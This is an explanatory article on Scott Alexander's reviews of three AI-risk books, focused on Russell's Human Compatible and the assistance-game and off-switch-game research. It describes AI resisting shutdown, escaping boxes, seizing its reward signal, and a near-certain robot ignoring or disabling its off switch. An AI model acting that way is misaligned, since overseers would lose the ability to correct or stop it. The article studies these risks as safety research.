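# Scott Alexander's reviews of Human Compatible, What We Owe the Future and If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

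## The reviewer, the three books and the terms of the debate

Scott Alexander is an American psychiatrist and essayist. His blog, first Slate Star Codex and now Astral Codex Ten, is one of the main gathering places of the rationalist community, a loose movement centred on the San Francisco Bay Area whose members try to reason more accurately and took an early interest in the dangers of artificial intelligence. Three of his many book reviews cover books that bear on whether advanced AI could end or permanently ruin human civilisation: Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (reviewed in January 2020), William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (August 2022), and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025).

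Alexander is his middle name; his surname is Siskind. In the early 2010s he blogged under his full name. In *Still Alive* (2021), on Astral Codex Ten, he writes that an interviewer for a psychiatry post he badly wanted had found the blog and asked pointedly whether it made him unprofessional. He didn't get that job or several others, found no training place that year, and nearly gave up on medicine. So he removed as much of the old site from the web as he could and started again without the surname. (In a shorter account, *Statement on New York Times Article*, he writes that he had left out his surname since college; the two accounts don't quite match.) Slate Star Codex opened in February 2013 and grew to 1,557 posts on psychiatry, medicine, philosophy, politics and AI. He never worked in the technology industry, but some of his keenest readers did, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has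 praised the blog.

In June 2020 a technology reporter at the New York Times was preparing an article on the blog. He told Alexander (2020) that it would be mostly positive, but that he had discovered Alexander's surname and would print it. Alexander objected that patients who can read their psychiatrist's daily thoughts end up in too personal a relationship with him, and he feared for his safety. On the evening of Monday 22 June, the Washington Free Beacon reported, he deleted everything and left one post explaining why, which 513,000 people read. The Times held off publishing. The old posts went back online in July with comments closed, but trolls spread his surname anyway. To prepare for living with publicity, Alexander took advice on his security, left his job, set up his own small practice, and accepted an offer from the newsletter company Substack. He opened Astral Codex Ten on 21 January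 2021 with a post giving his real name. The Times ran its article three weeks later, and Alexander published a rebuttal. He had reviewed *Human Compatible* on the old blog, five months before he deleted it, and he reviewed the other two books on Astral Codex Ten, which he writes under his real name and for an income.

### The three books

Russell teaches computer science at Berkeley and co-wrote the leading textbook on AI. *Human Compatible*, published in October 2019, argues that the field is wrong to build machines that optimise a fixed objective. This is tolerable while machines are weak, but dangerous once they can outthink the people who chose the objective. Russell proposes machines that start out uncertain about what humans want and have to find out. He wrote for the general reader, with anecdotes from his own life and stories about a household robot called Robbie. In Slate Star Codex's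 *Book Review* of 30 January 2020, Alexander could picture his own mother reading it and nodding along.

MacAskill was an associate professor of philosophy at Oxford when *What We Owe the Future* appeared in August 2022, and one of the founders of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort. He argues that people alive today have obligations to the enormous number who may live after them, and that some present choices could help or harm those people. AI is only one of his subjects, alongside pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and technological stagnation. The book is aimed at newcomers. Piper, in *What We Owe The Future*, her review for the magazine Asterisk, says it presents itself as an introduction to the longtermist movement, and MacAskill closes with advice on what readers should do with their careers. The launch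 received wide press coverage. *Media*, the list of appearances on MacAskill's website, includes a New Yorker profile dated 15 August and a TIME cover story dated 22 August. The review by Alexander (2022), *Book Review*, came out on 23 August.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, went on sale on 16 September 2025. Its subtitle, *Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All*, states the main claim, and the book also calls on governments to stop the development of such systems at once. The British publisher's page for the book likens superintelligence to "a global suicide bomb". The book has three parts, which explain why AI is dangerous, tell an invented story of how the disaster might unfold, and set out what to do. Yudkowsky and Soares had both written about the subject at great length for years, mostly for people who already followed it, but they wanted this book to reach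 everyone else. Collier remarks in *More Was Possible*, another Asterisk review, that the book was not for people like her, who had already waded through the field's internal arguments.

Alexander published his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* before the book came out on 16 September 2025, and he invites readers to pre-order it. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *Book Review* (2025), an audio reading of the post, is dated four days earlier, 12 September. The post went up that day or shortly before.

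### The terms

Superintelligence means an AI that outperforms humans at practically every intellectual task, rather than only at chess, law exams or the work of one profession. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the word with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which Alexander uses as his point of comparison for Russell. In an October 2025 post, reproduced under *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in a third-party index of the blog, Alexander complains that the New York Times review of the book accused Yudkowsky and Soares of never defining superintelligence, although they define it on page 4.

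Alignment is getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or users intend; a misaligned system pursues something else. This can go wrong in more than one way. Engineers may specify the wrong goal, so that the machine does what they told it to do but produces a result nobody wants. Russell's everyday examples are of this kind, such as social media systems that optimise one easily described quantity when people care about many things. Yudkowsky and Soares worry mostly about another problem, in which engineers pick a reasonable goal but end up with a machine that has a different one. Nobody writes a modern AI system's goals into it line by line. Instead, a training process adjusts the system until its behaviour scores well, and a system could score well for many different reasons, some of which would lead it to behave very differently once it had more power or faced new circumstances.

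An aligned system isn't necessarily benign, since one that does what its user intends would also serve a dictator. Alexander raises this case when he explains MacAskill's view that a regime with a monopoly on AI might build a surveillance state that no one could ever overthrow.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* that MacAskill thinks an AI takeover would in some sense not count as extinction, because the AI would still exist. Because the definition also covers permanent loss of prospects, it hardly matters whether a takeover is called extinction. A takeover that people could never reverse would be an existential catastrophe whether or not anyone survived it.

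The usual argument for setting extinction apart from other enormous disasters comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, whose comparison MacAskill borrows. Parfit compared three outcomes for a world of ten billion people: peace, a nuclear war that kills nine billion, and a slightly larger war that kills all ten billion. Most people feel that the biggest difference is between peace and the smaller war, which kills nine billion people. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was bigger, because the last billion deaths also rule out everyone who would have lived afterwards.

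Longtermism (Alexander writes "long-termism") is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. MacAskill introduces it with a hiker who drops a glass bottle on a trail where a barefoot child will one day step on the shards. Most people think the hiker should pick up the pieces, even if the child won't come along for a year or a thousand years. MacAskill then estimates that about 50 quadrillion people are still to come if the population stays about the same and humanity lasts another 500 million years. That is eight billion people, replaced roughly every eighty years, a little over six million times.

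Piper (2022), in *What We Owe The Future*, says effective altruists mostly accept this much, but she questions whether anyone can shape a future that distant. Near-termism is the rival approach of choosing causes by their effect on people who are alive now or soon will be.

The slang term p(doom) means a person's stated probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable catastrophe. These figures are judgements, and two people may be estimating different events. In his 2025 review in Astral Codex Ten, Alexander says most people in AI safety would put the probability of AI turning against humanity "in a catastrophic way" at something like 5, 15 or 30 per cent. He estimates that Yudkowsky and Soares's institute would put the probability of AI wiping out humanity at around 95 to 99 per cent, but adds that its people are cagey about the number.

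The title of their book, though, is a conditional rather than a p(doom). According to a *Book Review* on LessWrong, the forum that Yudkowsky founded in 2009, it means that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence under anything like present conditions, with anything close to current techniques. A reader could fully accept this claim and still have a modest p(doom), because she expects that nobody will manage to build superintelligence, or that the techniques will have changed by the time somebody does.

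The two books wholly about AI each have an institute behind them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that Yudkowsky founded and Soares leads as president. Alexander calls it the original AI safety organisation. Yudkowsky began by trying to build a general AI, and Transformer's *Book Review* presents him as something like a figure from Greek tragedy, a man who saw that his own project might be deadly and turned to warning people about it. By 2022 he had all but given up hope. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, recalls a post of 1 April that year in which Yudkowsky announced, ostensibly as an April Fool's joke, that the institute's new strategy was "death with dignity".

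Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), his research group at Berkeley, in 2016. The half of *Human Compatible* that proposes a solution draws on the group's research into how a machine might learn what people want.

### Alexander's ties to the authors

Alexander already had connections to these authors or their movements. His connection to Russell was the weakest of the three. Russell quotes him in *Human Compatible*, so the index has an entry for the Slate Star Codex blog, at pages 146 and 169–70. Alexander tells his readers about the entry in a joke about which words the index contains and which it lacks.

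Alexander is connected to MacAskill more through the effective altruism movement than personally. He explains at the start of his review that he pre-ordered *What We Owe the Future* because the movement's leaders had asked everyone in March 2022 to do so to help with publicity. His blog, Slate Star Codex, also brought people into the movement. When Rethink Charity surveyed effective altruists in 2017 about how they had first heard of the movement, the blog ranked fourth, just ahead of 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation that MacAskill co-founded.

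His ties to Yudkowsky are much older and more personal. As a new college graduate trying to make sense of the world, Alexander found a few bloggers who seemed to think the way he did, and he remembers Yudkowsky most clearly. In 2021 he said he had been an embarrassing fanboy of these bloggers for many years, and kind of still was. He also wrote for LessWrong. About fifteen years before the 2025 review, he was one of the people who gingerly told Yudkowsky that writing Harry Potter fan fiction might not be the best use of his time. He also helped publicize the new book. The same index of his blog lists a July 2025 post in which he told readers that pre-orders would be especially helpful if they supported the cause, and a later one in which he passed on announcements from the book's team.

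Other commitments inclined him against Yudkowsky and Soares. Alexander had argued with them before about how suddenly a dangerous AI would arrive. In 2024, when he was deciding on grants for AI safety, he asked MIRI why he should fund it instead of its better-connected rivals, and MIRI answered "moral clarity". He had also worked on AI 2027, a scenario of the near future published in 2025 with the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and others, so he had a competing story of his own when he judged the one in the middle of *If Anyone Builds It*. He also says he has good relations with AI companies, whose main work Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to ban.

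## Human Compatible: the case for worry and the fear of crying wolf

Alexander admired *Human Compatible* partly for its arguments and partly because Russell wrote it. Until then, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had been the book that showed a serious thinker worrying about AI, but Russell's was newer and written by an AI researcher. Alexander calls the new book important "as an artifact", and he thinks chapter 6, "The Not-So-Great Debate", is its best part in that respect. In it, Russell goes through the reasons other AI researchers give for not worrying, and writes that he has yet to see a reasonable objection to the view that badly designed superintelligent machines would be a serious risk to humanity.

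### Russell's replies to the sceptics

Russell barely bothers to answer some of the objections. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an October 2019 magazine article he based on the chapter, he lists a few that he says he has read or heard at conferences. One is that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and haven't taken over the world, so superhuman AI won't either. Another is that no machine has ever killed millions of people, so none will.

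Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, argues more cleverly that intelligence has many dimensions, so it is meaningless to call a machine "smarter than humans". Russell replies that chimpanzees probably beat people at some short-term memory tasks, such as recalling a string of digits, so by Kelly's reasoning it would also be meaningless to call humans smarter than chimpanzees. Yet chimpanzees survive only because humans let them. "Smarter" may be a fuzzy word, but humans have enough of whatever it refers to that other species are at their mercy, and people could end up in the same position with machines. Russell was still using the comparison in September 2026, in an NDTV interview titled *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*. He says there that chimpanzees can't understand how humans could wipe them out because they can't comprehend nuclear weapons,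 and that people may be just as unable to picture what a superintelligence could do to them.

Andrew Ng, a prominent machine-learning researcher, compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell argues that if astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, people wouldn't wait until 2068 to start work, because nobody could know in advance how long a solution would take. He also thinks the Mars comparison is wrong because nobody is trying to move billions of people there, while companies and governments are investing heavily in more capable AI. He says a fairer comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

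Alexander enjoyed all this. He calls the technique "proving too much", which means showing that an argument, if it worked, would also prove something obviously false. He also praises Russell's common sense in applying to AI the same logic people use on easier questions.

Alexander finds Russell more patient with people who grant that there is a problem but think it has an easy solution. The most popular solution is to switch the machine off. As Alexander paraphrases Russell's reply, a truly malicious AI would hide its malice and stop people from disabling it. Russell's own argument is better than the paraphrase because it doesn't need any malice. Whatever a machine's objective is, the machine will fail at it if someone turns it off, so a clever enough machine will take steps to prevent that. Russell uses the same point against Yann LeCun, then Facebook's head of AI research, who holds that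 AIs won't have an instinct for self-preservation unless people build one in. AIs don't need the instinct if staying switched on is useful for nearly any goal.

The argument assumes that the machine has a fixed objective. Russell wants engineers to drop that assumption and build machines that are unsure what people want. He still supports off switches, and in a later interview with *TI pioneer*, from Estonia's public broadcaster ERR, he says a universal one for AI agents is technically difficult but essential. It would need a cryptographic shutdown code that a dangerous model couldn't crack, disable or escape by copying itself.

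The next easy solution is to keep the AI in a box, cut off from the world. Russell answers that a smart enough AI would probably find some way to affect the world anyway. Alexander thinks Russell could have made a better argument from his own picture of the future, which has thousands of AIs that nearly everybody uses for nearly everything, from driving cars to choosing what people see on social media. Nobody could keep all of those in boxes, any more than they could keep electricity in one. Even if a box could hold an AI, people wouldn't use one, which in practice is just as bad as a box that fails.

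The last solution is for humans to merge with the machines so they don't fall behind. Alexander gives Russell's reply as "Sounds hard." That's a weak reply, since controlling a superintelligence also sounds hard and Russell wants people to try it.

### How much follows from the weak claim

Russell is rude about his opponents, and Alexander asks whether he and Russell are going too far. He decides they aren't, because Russell's position is so modest. Bostrom had focused much of his attention on extreme scenarios, including a very fast takeoff from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. Russell only has to defend the claim that if technology keeps advancing, AIs will at some point become smarter than humans, and maybe people should worry about it. Alexander says anyone who denies this has to make a strained argument, such as that there is no such thing as intelligence.

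Alexander is right that "maybe we should worry" is hard to deny, but it justifies only some early research, and Russell wanted more than that. Early research makes sense because it costs little, the stakes are high and nobody knows how long the work will take.

The economist Robin Hanson pressed the point in *Russell's Human Compatible*, a review on his blog Overcoming Bias later in 2020. He says Russell sounds as if he's asking for a few people to look into the problem, when he is really asking AI and its neighbouring fields to abandon their standard method. Engineers would have to stop building systems that optimise simple fixed objectives, the way a GPS minimises travel time, and instead build systems that work out what all humans want from data about what humans have done. Hanson thinks Russell hasn't made nearly a good enough case for such a big change. Astronomers who spot an asteroid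 know what it is and when it will arrive. With AI, Hanson says, people know only that some sort of "thing" will interact with them in some way at some future time, and they will know a lot more about it a decade beforehand. He compares this to a warning about nuclear weapons in 1500, when the sensible response would have been to save up resources and wait.

Russell's answer, which Hanson quotes, is that if an intelligence explosion comes before anyone has learned to control machines that are only slightly superhuman, there will be no time left to learn. But this assumes a fast takeoff, and Alexander had just praised Russell for not relying on one. Alexander had made the connection himself five years earlier, in *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a Slate Star Codex post of May 2015. He wrote that disagreements about how quickly to act seemed to hinge mostly on whether people could deal with the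 problem when they came to it, or whether a "hard" (sudden) takeoff would move too quickly for that. If the takeoff is gradual, Russell can still say that nobody knows how long the solution will take, but Hanson can reply that people will learn what they need as they go.

Hanson's advice to wait works only if the warning signs come early enough and the first failures aren't fatal. His comparison with the year 1500 also looks weaker than it did in 2020. In the passages Hanson quotes, Russell suggested a timeline of about eighty years and was fairly confident of some breathing space. By September 2026, the heads of leading AI companies were arguing in public about whether to slow down.

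Russell's demands have grown as well. He told NDTV that slowing down is like driving towards a cliff at 40 miles an hour instead of 60. He wants a barrier that stops anyone from releasing an AI system until its makers have shown that it meets safety requirements, as with aeroplanes and medicines. The weak claim couldn't support that, and he no longer relies on it. According to Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026), he told his audience that engineers at leading AI companies had put the risk of human extinction from their work at 60 or 70 per cent. That's second-hand testimony from people he didn't name, but if the figure is even roughly right, a barrier is easy to justify.

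### "Skeptics" and "believers"

Russell closes the chapter with a quotation suggesting that the two sides barely disagree. In it, the "skeptics" think somebody should "get a couple of bright people to start working on preliminary aspects" of the problem, but that nobody should panic or try to ban AI research. The "believers" insist on the same two points in the reverse order. Alexander reprints the passage and adds that he couldn't have put it better himself.

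This is a joke, because he wrote it himself. It comes from his 2015 post, though he doesn't say so in the review. Overcoming Bias names him as the author.

In 2015 he had some evidence for it. He quoted LeCun, perhaps the most vocal sceptic, as saying that even if an AI uprising was very unlikely and far off, people still needed to think about it and design precautions. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, whom journalists also often cited against the worriers, thought even a small chance worth some effort. Alexander opposed bans more firmly than the quotation suggests. He said that sceptics kept saying anyone who demanded a ban on AI research was an idiot, that he agreed wholeheartedly, and that the leaders of the AI risk movement did too. Ten years later Yudkowsky and Soares, as prominent as any of those leaders, published a book calling for a ban.

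In the Slate Star Codex post, a few paragraphs after the passage, Alexander admits to "very serious differences of opinion in how quickly we need to act". Without that admission the passage is misleading, since both camps could agree on a small first step and still disagree about everything after it. The passage also understates Russell's position. His magazine article ends by calling for a substantial amount of work to rebuild the foundations of AI, which a couple of bright people couldn't do.

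In *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?*, a review for Physics Today, Dihal (2020) agreed with the quotation that a few brilliant people should think about superintelligence, but she stressed "a few". She thought too many writers were occupied with the subject when existing AI was already doing harm, for instance through algorithmic injustice. Alexander, by contrast, thought Russell had made too much of the harms of existing AI.

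### The chapter on misuse

In an earlier chapter, Russell covers ways people already misuse AI or soon might, including surveillance, drones, deepfakes, biased algorithms, lost jobs and social media. Alexander grants that some of these are "pretty worrying", but he thinks four of them are not, or are less worrying than newspapers suggest.

Alexander starts with deepfakes, which are realistic forged videos. Commentators were predicting the end of truth in politics, and in one scenario a forged video of the President started a nuclear war. Deepfakes had already been around for a couple of years, and Alexander knew of no consequence worse than teenagers making pornography. He also doesn't see why a forged video should fool a nuclear commander when a forged memo wouldn't.

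Alexander says most of the popular examples of algorithmic bias arise because several reasonable definitions of "unbiased" conflict, and it is mathematically impossible for an algorithm or a human to satisfy them all at once. He had never seen anyone prove that algorithms are in general more biased than humans.

On radicalisation, he cites a study finding that social media use didn't increase support for right-wing populism, and others finding that YouTube's recommendations don't tend to radicalise viewers and may do the reverse. He adds that some people think this is true only of YouTube's newer algorithm and that the old one was much worse. On jobs, he refers to his own earlier review of the evidence and says automation still didn't seem to be destroying them, and might not in the near future.

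Alexander concedes that a careful reader will find most of these objections in Russell's own text. He complains that a careless reader will miss them, because Russell leads with the terrifying possibility and puts the evidence against it in the middle of the sentence. Alexander understands why Russell writes this way. Newspapers have already persuaded people that AI is causing trouble, so Russell only has to add that future AI will cause more of the same trouble. This is a large part of how he writes about superintelligence without sounding weird.

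But it made Alexander nervous. Some people dismiss global warming because climatologists once worried about global cooling. He says they are wrong about the history, but in 2040 somebody might ask why we should believe AI scientists about superintelligence when they used to worry about deepfakes, and that person might have a point. If the people who warn about AI fall for every panic, they could lose their credibility before the warning that matters. He knows it is odd for people who fear killer superintelligence to be embarrassed by people who fear fake videos, but he argues that a claim about the present can be flatly wrong in a way that a claim about the distant future can't. For example, he thinks runaway global warming is more likely to boil the world in a hundred years than San Francisco was to reach 75 degrees the next day, when the forecast was 59.

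Alexander then partly retracts this. He says society doesn't seem to punish people for being wrong, and asks whether those who insisted that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction ever lost any status. He concludes that Russell's approach is probably "a brilliant rhetorical strategy with no downsides", and his only remaining objection is a feeling of "ick".

In the first comment under the review, Zack Davis told Alexander to listen to the feeling. Alexander had treated accuracy as a way of keeping people's trust. Davis says readers also need accurate information to make up their own minds, so a writer should report the evidence and arguments that actually convinced him, and readers can combine them with everything else they know. This is a better argument than Alexander's because it doesn't depend on anybody getting caught. It may not count against Russell's honesty, though. In his magazine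 article, Russell states flatly that social media algorithms have had "disastrous consequences for democratic systems", and he seems to believe it. Alexander wonders at the end of the review whether Russell used no rhetorical strategy and was simply retracing how he came to worry.

### The four judgements in 2026

Alexander's fear of crying wolf makes sense only if the alarms were false, and he has turned out to be largely wrong about deepfakes. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent fraudsters about 25 million dollars after a video call with forged versions of his colleagues. Alexander had shrugged off deepfake pornography as what happens with every new technology, but in May 2025 the United States passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including computer-generated ones. He has been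 right so far that no forged video would start a nuclear war.

His mathematical point about bias can't go out of date, but the matter is less settled in practice. In May 2025 a federal judge in California let job applicants over forty proceed as a group against Workday, whose software screens applications for many employers. They allege age discrimination but haven't proved it, and the case can't show whether human recruiters would have been fairer. But Alexander's comparison between humans and algorithms leaves out that a biased program could affect every employer that uses it, while a biased recruiter affects only one.

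His view on radicalisation has held up better. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) changed how much hostile partisan material more than a thousand X users saw over ten days. Their feelings towards the other party shifted by about two points on a hundred-point scale. So the ranking of posts does affect people, but feeling slightly colder towards the other party is far from becoming an extremist.

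Alexander was right about jobs for several years, and mass unemployment still hasn't arrived. But *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) found in American payroll records a relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, even as overall employment kept growing. Economists still disagree about how much of this decline AI caused. If AI caused most of it, the sceptic of 2040 will find it harder to cite fears of job losses as an example of a silly panic.

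## Human Compatible: machines that learn what people want

In chapters 7 and 8 of *Human Compatible*, Russell sets out his alternative to giving machines a fixed objective. He proposes a machine whose only goal is to satisfy human preferences. The machine is initially uncertain about what those preferences are, so it uses what people say and do as evidence.

Alexander expected these chapters to be the most exciting for anybody who had read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and then stopped paying attention. Bostrom ended by calling for work on controlling a superintelligence and explaining why it would be very hard. Russell reports what his Berkeley laboratory has managed since. In the Slate Star Codex review, Alexander says it's hard to convey how encouraging this is to people who haven't spent long nights wondering whether the problem could be solved at all. He tells them they may want to be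 really grateful for Russell and people like him.

### Commands as evidence

Alexander explains the idea with the paperclip maximiser, an old thought experiment from Yudkowsky and Bostrom. Somebody orders an AI to make paperclips. If the AI is powerful enough, it bulldozes forests for paperclip mines, makes uselessly tiny paperclips so it can make more of them, and attacks anyone who tries to switch it off. Alexander remembers a big chunk of Bostrom's book as one example after another of why adding exceptions to the order doesn't work.

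Under Russell's proposal, the machine's goal is to do what the person wants, and it treats the order "Make paperclips!" only as evidence of what that is. It knows enough about the world to put most of its probability on something modest, such as bending a particular metal rod into paperclips. If a little probability remains on converting the entire world into paperclips, the machine asks, because acting on a wrong guess would take it further from its goal.

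Next, Alexander imagines that the AI starts converting his dog into paperclips. He shouts and lunges for the off switch. The AI doesn't know which of its actions he objects to, or why, but his lunge is strong evidence that it is doing something he doesn't want. So it stays still and lets him turn it off, because that serves his preferences better than staying on.

Russell also thinks the proposal solves wireheading, in which an AI seizes the reward signal instead of doing the work it is meant to reward. Suppose an AI gets its reward whenever its owner thanks it for completing a task. A weak AI has to complete the task, but a strong one can hold the owner at gunpoint until he has said thank you a million times. Russell blames this on a confusion between the signal and the reward. If "thank you" is only evidence that the owner is satisfied, the AI gains nothing by forcing him to say it. This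 works only if the machine knows that frightened people say things they don't mean, so the proposal depends heavily on how well the machine understands people.

### The assistance game

Russell's laboratory, CHAI, had turned the idea into mathematics three years before the book came out. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) builds on inverse reinforcement learning, an older technique in which a program watches somebody act and works out what goal would make those actions sensible. Russell, who co-wrote the paper, had helped to invent the technique. The paper describes two flaws in using it to give a robot its goals. First, a robot that watches people in the morning and adopts their goal will want coffee for itself, when it should want the person to have some. Second, the technique assumes that people act as efficiently as they can, as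 if no robot were there, but somebody who wants a robot to learn about coffee would do better to explain the steps and show it where the spare supplies are.

So they defined a game between a human and a robot, called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL. According to *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, a forum post, researchers later switched to "assistance game" because "cooperative" already had another meaning in game theory. At the start, a random draw sets the state of the world and a parameter, θ, which encodes what the human wants. The human sees θ, but the robot knows only how likely each value was. At every step, both players see the state of the world, act, and see what the other did. Both then receive the same reward, which depends on θ. Because they share a reward, the robot does better by learning what the human wants and the human does better by teaching it, though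 the rules don't require either.

In the paper's example, a human and a robot make office supplies. Each paperclip is worth θ to the human and each staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1. She goes first and can make two items in any mix. The robot can then make either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she considers only her own turn, she makes two staples, worth 1.02 to her. The robot infers that she likes staples and makes 90, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she gets only 1.00, but the robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 on her turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's. Under the best joint plan, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, roughly 0.45 to 0.55.

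### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a second paper by the same four researchers that year, reduces the question of control to a single decision. A robot is considering an action and has three choices. It can act at once, for instance by disabling its off switch first. It can switch itself off, which has a value of zero. Or it can announce the action and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

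Suppose the robot believes the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. If it acts at once, its expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. If it switches itself off, it gets 0. If it waits for the human to decide, and she knows what the action is worth to her and judges perfectly, she allows it in the good case and stops it in the bad one, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot needs no special rule about off switches to choose waiting, because it is trying to get the human what she wants and she knows something it doesn't.

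Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this holds generally. If the human judges perfectly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot is at all unsure whether the action is good or bad. Even if the probability that the action is good rises to 0.99, waiting is worth 9.9 and acting at once is worth 9.7.

But people make mistakes. Say the human makes the wrong call with probability q, whichever kind of action it is. She now blocks some good actions and lets through some bad ones, so waiting is worth 6(1 − q) − 8q, or 6 − 14q. That beats switching off only while q is below 3/7, about 43 per cent. A robot this unsure should listen even to a very poor judge. As the robot grows surer, the case for listening to her weakens:

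| How sure the robot is that the action is good | Act at once | Switch itself off | Wait for a judge who errs with probability q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 per cent | −2 | 0 | 6 − 14q |
| 95 per cent | 8.5 | 0 | 9.5 − 10.5q |
| Certain | 10 | 0 | 10 − 10q |

If the judge is wrong one time in ten, the robot should stop asking when it is about 95 per cent sure. If it is certain, it should ignore any judge who ever makes mistakes.

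Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this is sometimes the right behaviour. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone shouldn't show the toddler a big red off switch. (Their model assumes people make mistakes mostly when little is at stake, which is more favourable to the human than a constant q, but the trade-off is the same.) They also warn designers against making a robot as uncertain as possible for the sake of safety. A robot that underrates what it knows will keep stopping to ask, so it will get less done, and the loss grows with the number of things it could be doing. The human does best when the robot is as uncertain as the evidence warrants.

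"The Off-Switch Game" concedes at the end that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information in its model. If there were other sources, the paper says, the robot might have an incentive to disable its off switch, learn what it needs to know, and only then decide. In the example, a robot that could find out for itself what the action is worth would act in the good case and hold back in the bad one, for an expected payoff of 6. That is the same as it gets by deferring to a perfect judge, and more than it gets by deferring to a fallible one.

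### What the review left out

Alexander wrote that the idea sounds almost trivial when written out, but that there was "a lot of controversial math involved" in making it work, all of which he had skipped. The AI in his example stops turning the dog into paperclips because it is still unsure what he wants and has no better way to find out than letting him decide. He left out these conditions and wrote as if they would always hold.

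Alexander himself raised one serious problem, which he took from Russell. The machine has to start with a prior, a list of the things people might want and how likely each one is, and update it as evidence comes in. In Russell's example, a robot gets excellent evidence that somebody values paperclips at 80 cents. In fact she values them at 80 cents on weekends and 12 cents on weekdays. If the robot's list never included prices that change with the day of the week, no amount of evidence will bring it to the truth, because updating can't raise a probability that starts at zero. If the list includes every conceivable pattern, the robot can never generalise. It learns only that this person values paperclips at 80 cents at 12:08 in the morning on 14 January while standing in her bedroom. Russell admits there's no working example of an AI that solves this, but says the general idea fits within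 current thinking about machine learning. Alexander found this "half-meaningless and half-reassuring".

Alexander sent readers with "a more technical bent" to an article by Yudkowsky and to some discussion in the AI Alignment Newsletter, but didn't explain what either argued. Readers who didn't follow the links would have come away thinking that Russell had more or less solved the off-switch problem.

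Critics had disputed this for years. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), Carey, then an assistant research fellow at MIRI, agrees that a machine that is learning people's values has a reason to follow a shutdown instruction if the instruction gives it information about which actions are valuable. But he describes situations in which the machine loses that reason because a programmer has made a mistake in the part of it that represents what people might want. This is a problem for the method because people want an off switch mainly in case the programmers have made a mistake.

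### Alexander's second look

Nearly three years after the review, Alexander wrote about the criticism in depth. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) is about an article setting out MIRI's case against CHAI's plan. He says he struggled with the article for a really long time.

Alexander distinguishes two ways to succeed at alignment. A sovereign AI is so good that nobody ever wants to stop or redirect it. It would treat a command as information about what people want and act on that. Nobody expects to build one on the first try, or even the thousandth. A corrigible AI lets people stop it and change it when it goes wrong, so its makers can try ten thousand times and may eventually get a sovereign. An AI with a definite goal won't be corrigible, because it would resist reprogramming for the same reason that it would resist the off switch. The proposed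 fix is to make the AI uncertain about its goal. Alexander compares this to telling the AI that its goal is written on a piece of paper in an envelope in a safe deposit box, and that it can't look. An assistance game does the same, except that the goal is hidden in a human brain.

He can see this being useful in machines less intelligent than people. A babysitting robot ordered to take the children to the park on Saturdays would take them even if the park were on fire and their mother were barricading the door. A robot trying to work out what the mother wanted would take the barricade as a sign that she didn't want them to go.

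MIRI had two reasons for doubt. The first was that nobody knew how to build such a machine with modern methods. Inverse reinforcement learning had worked in cases like a model helicopter, where engineers wrote down a model of flight with a few blanks and filled them in using a skilled pilot's flying. The training process behind modern AI systems has no obvious place to insert "be unsure what people want". Nobody can insert "make paperclips" either, and this inability to choose an AI's goals is what most worries Yudkowsky and Soares in their book.

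MIRI also doubted that anyone who could build it would get it right. Economists describe a person's wants with a utility function, a single scale that ranks every outcome, but Alexander calls this a useful fiction for certain kinds of economic models. The reward centres of his brain would be a poor guide to what he wants, since the thing that would please them most is probably lots of heroin. His actions are hard to interpret too. He had written and rewritten the post several times that day, and he asks whether this reveals a preference for writing and deleting articles while cursing at the keyboard. Somebody has to give the machine rules for inferring what he really wants from behaviour like this, and has to get them right the first time, which is what the whole plan was meant to avoid.

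*The Specification Trap* (2025) makes a similar criticism of assistance games. The machine in an assistance game is unsure which utility function a person has but not whether she has one, so no evidence could lead it to conclude that a utility function is the wrong way to represent her.

### The sixth option

According to Alexander, CHAI's answer is that the machine doesn't have to be perfect, because it will let people correct it. Suppose an AI thinks humans are equally likely to want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips. A programmer screams and lunges for the off switch, so the AI rules out blue paperclips. It could then act on one of the remaining theories, make half red paperclips and half yellow staples, or let the programmer turn it off.

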